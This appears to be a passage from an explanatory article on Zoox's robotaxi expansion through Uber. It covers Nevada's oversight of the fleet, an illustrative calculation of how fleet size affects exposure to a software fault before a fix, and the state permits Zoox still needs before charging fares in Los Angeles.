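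State officials have some control over growth. Uber's subsidiary, Aviari, needs the regulator's approval before it changes its service area or operating limits, and the state can suspend or revoke a permit. Aviari must also inspect every vehicle, or have someone else do so, before first use and at least once a year, even though Uber does not maintain Zoox's robotaxis. An annual inspection can find worn brakes or a damaged sensor, but it is unlikely to reveal that the software will misjudge a car at a driveway.

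A larger fleet exposes more people to a fault before Zoox corrects it, although it does not make any single trip more dangerous. Zoox's 105 robotaxis drove about 2 million miles between March and August 2026, or roughly 13,000 a day. At the same rate per vehicle, 1,000 robotaxis would cover about 125,000 miles a day and 46 million a year.

Suppose a software fault causes one dangerous event per million miles on average, and Zoox needs 25 days to fix it after the first event, as it did with the smoke. This rate is illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

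| | 105 robotaxis | 1,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the first event | 76 days | 8 days |
| Miles driven during the 25-day repair | 0.33 million | 3.1 million |
| Further events expected before the fix | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Chance of at least one further event | 28% | 96% |

A fleet of 105 vehicles would probably finish the repair without another event, while a fleet of 1,000 would almost certainly have more. Keeping the smaller fleet on the road while engineers work on a fix may be a defensible risk, but doing so with the larger one would be much harder to justify. Zoox would need to pause the larger fleet sooner or repair it faster to keep the number of events the same.

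Growth also has a safety benefit. The fault would show up in the larger fleet in about a week instead of two and a half months, and in a year the fleet would drive almost as far as Waymo's cars did in the IIHS study. If Zoox published its mileage, researchers could then learn much more about its ordinary crashes. Zoox could get some of this benefit at lower risk by expanding in steps, as it had to under the 50-vehicle cap in 2025. NHTSA could use its Operational Authorizations to require these steps and set a clear standard of driving performance for each.

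As Zoox carries more riders, the risks are also changing. The airport service it added in September brings more suitcases into a cabin where loose luggage is a particular concern. Uber's customers can request rides at all hours and in greater numbers than Zoox's own app could attract. Live in the Future reports that Clark County has about 3,530 taxis, so a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would be more than a quarter that size. Emergency crews would encounter the robotaxis far more often than they do now.

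### What Los Angeles still requires

The federal exemption does not by itself allow Zoox to sell rides in Los Angeles. Claims Journal notes that charging fares still requires state and local approval. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless vehicle may operate on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may use it to carry the public.

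In California, Zoox needs a deployment permit from the DMV and a driverless deployment permit from the CPUC before it can charge for rides without a human driver. Testing and pilot permits allow a company to gain experience and carry some passengers free of charge. Zoox was still running an early rider program in San Francisco in November 2026, which suggests that it still held only testing and pilot permits. Its rides for employees, friends and family in Santa Monica are at a similarly early stage.

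The Part 555 exemption should help with the DMV, which expects a manufacturer to show that its vehicle meets federal standards or is exempt from them. The exemption does not cover how the vehicle drives or how the company will protect passengers, which the state reviews separately. It is also unclear whether Uber will need its own approval to dispatch Zoox's robotaxis in California, as its subsidiary did in Nevada. If it does, Zoox could be ready to charge for rides through its own app in Los Angeles before Uber can offer them.
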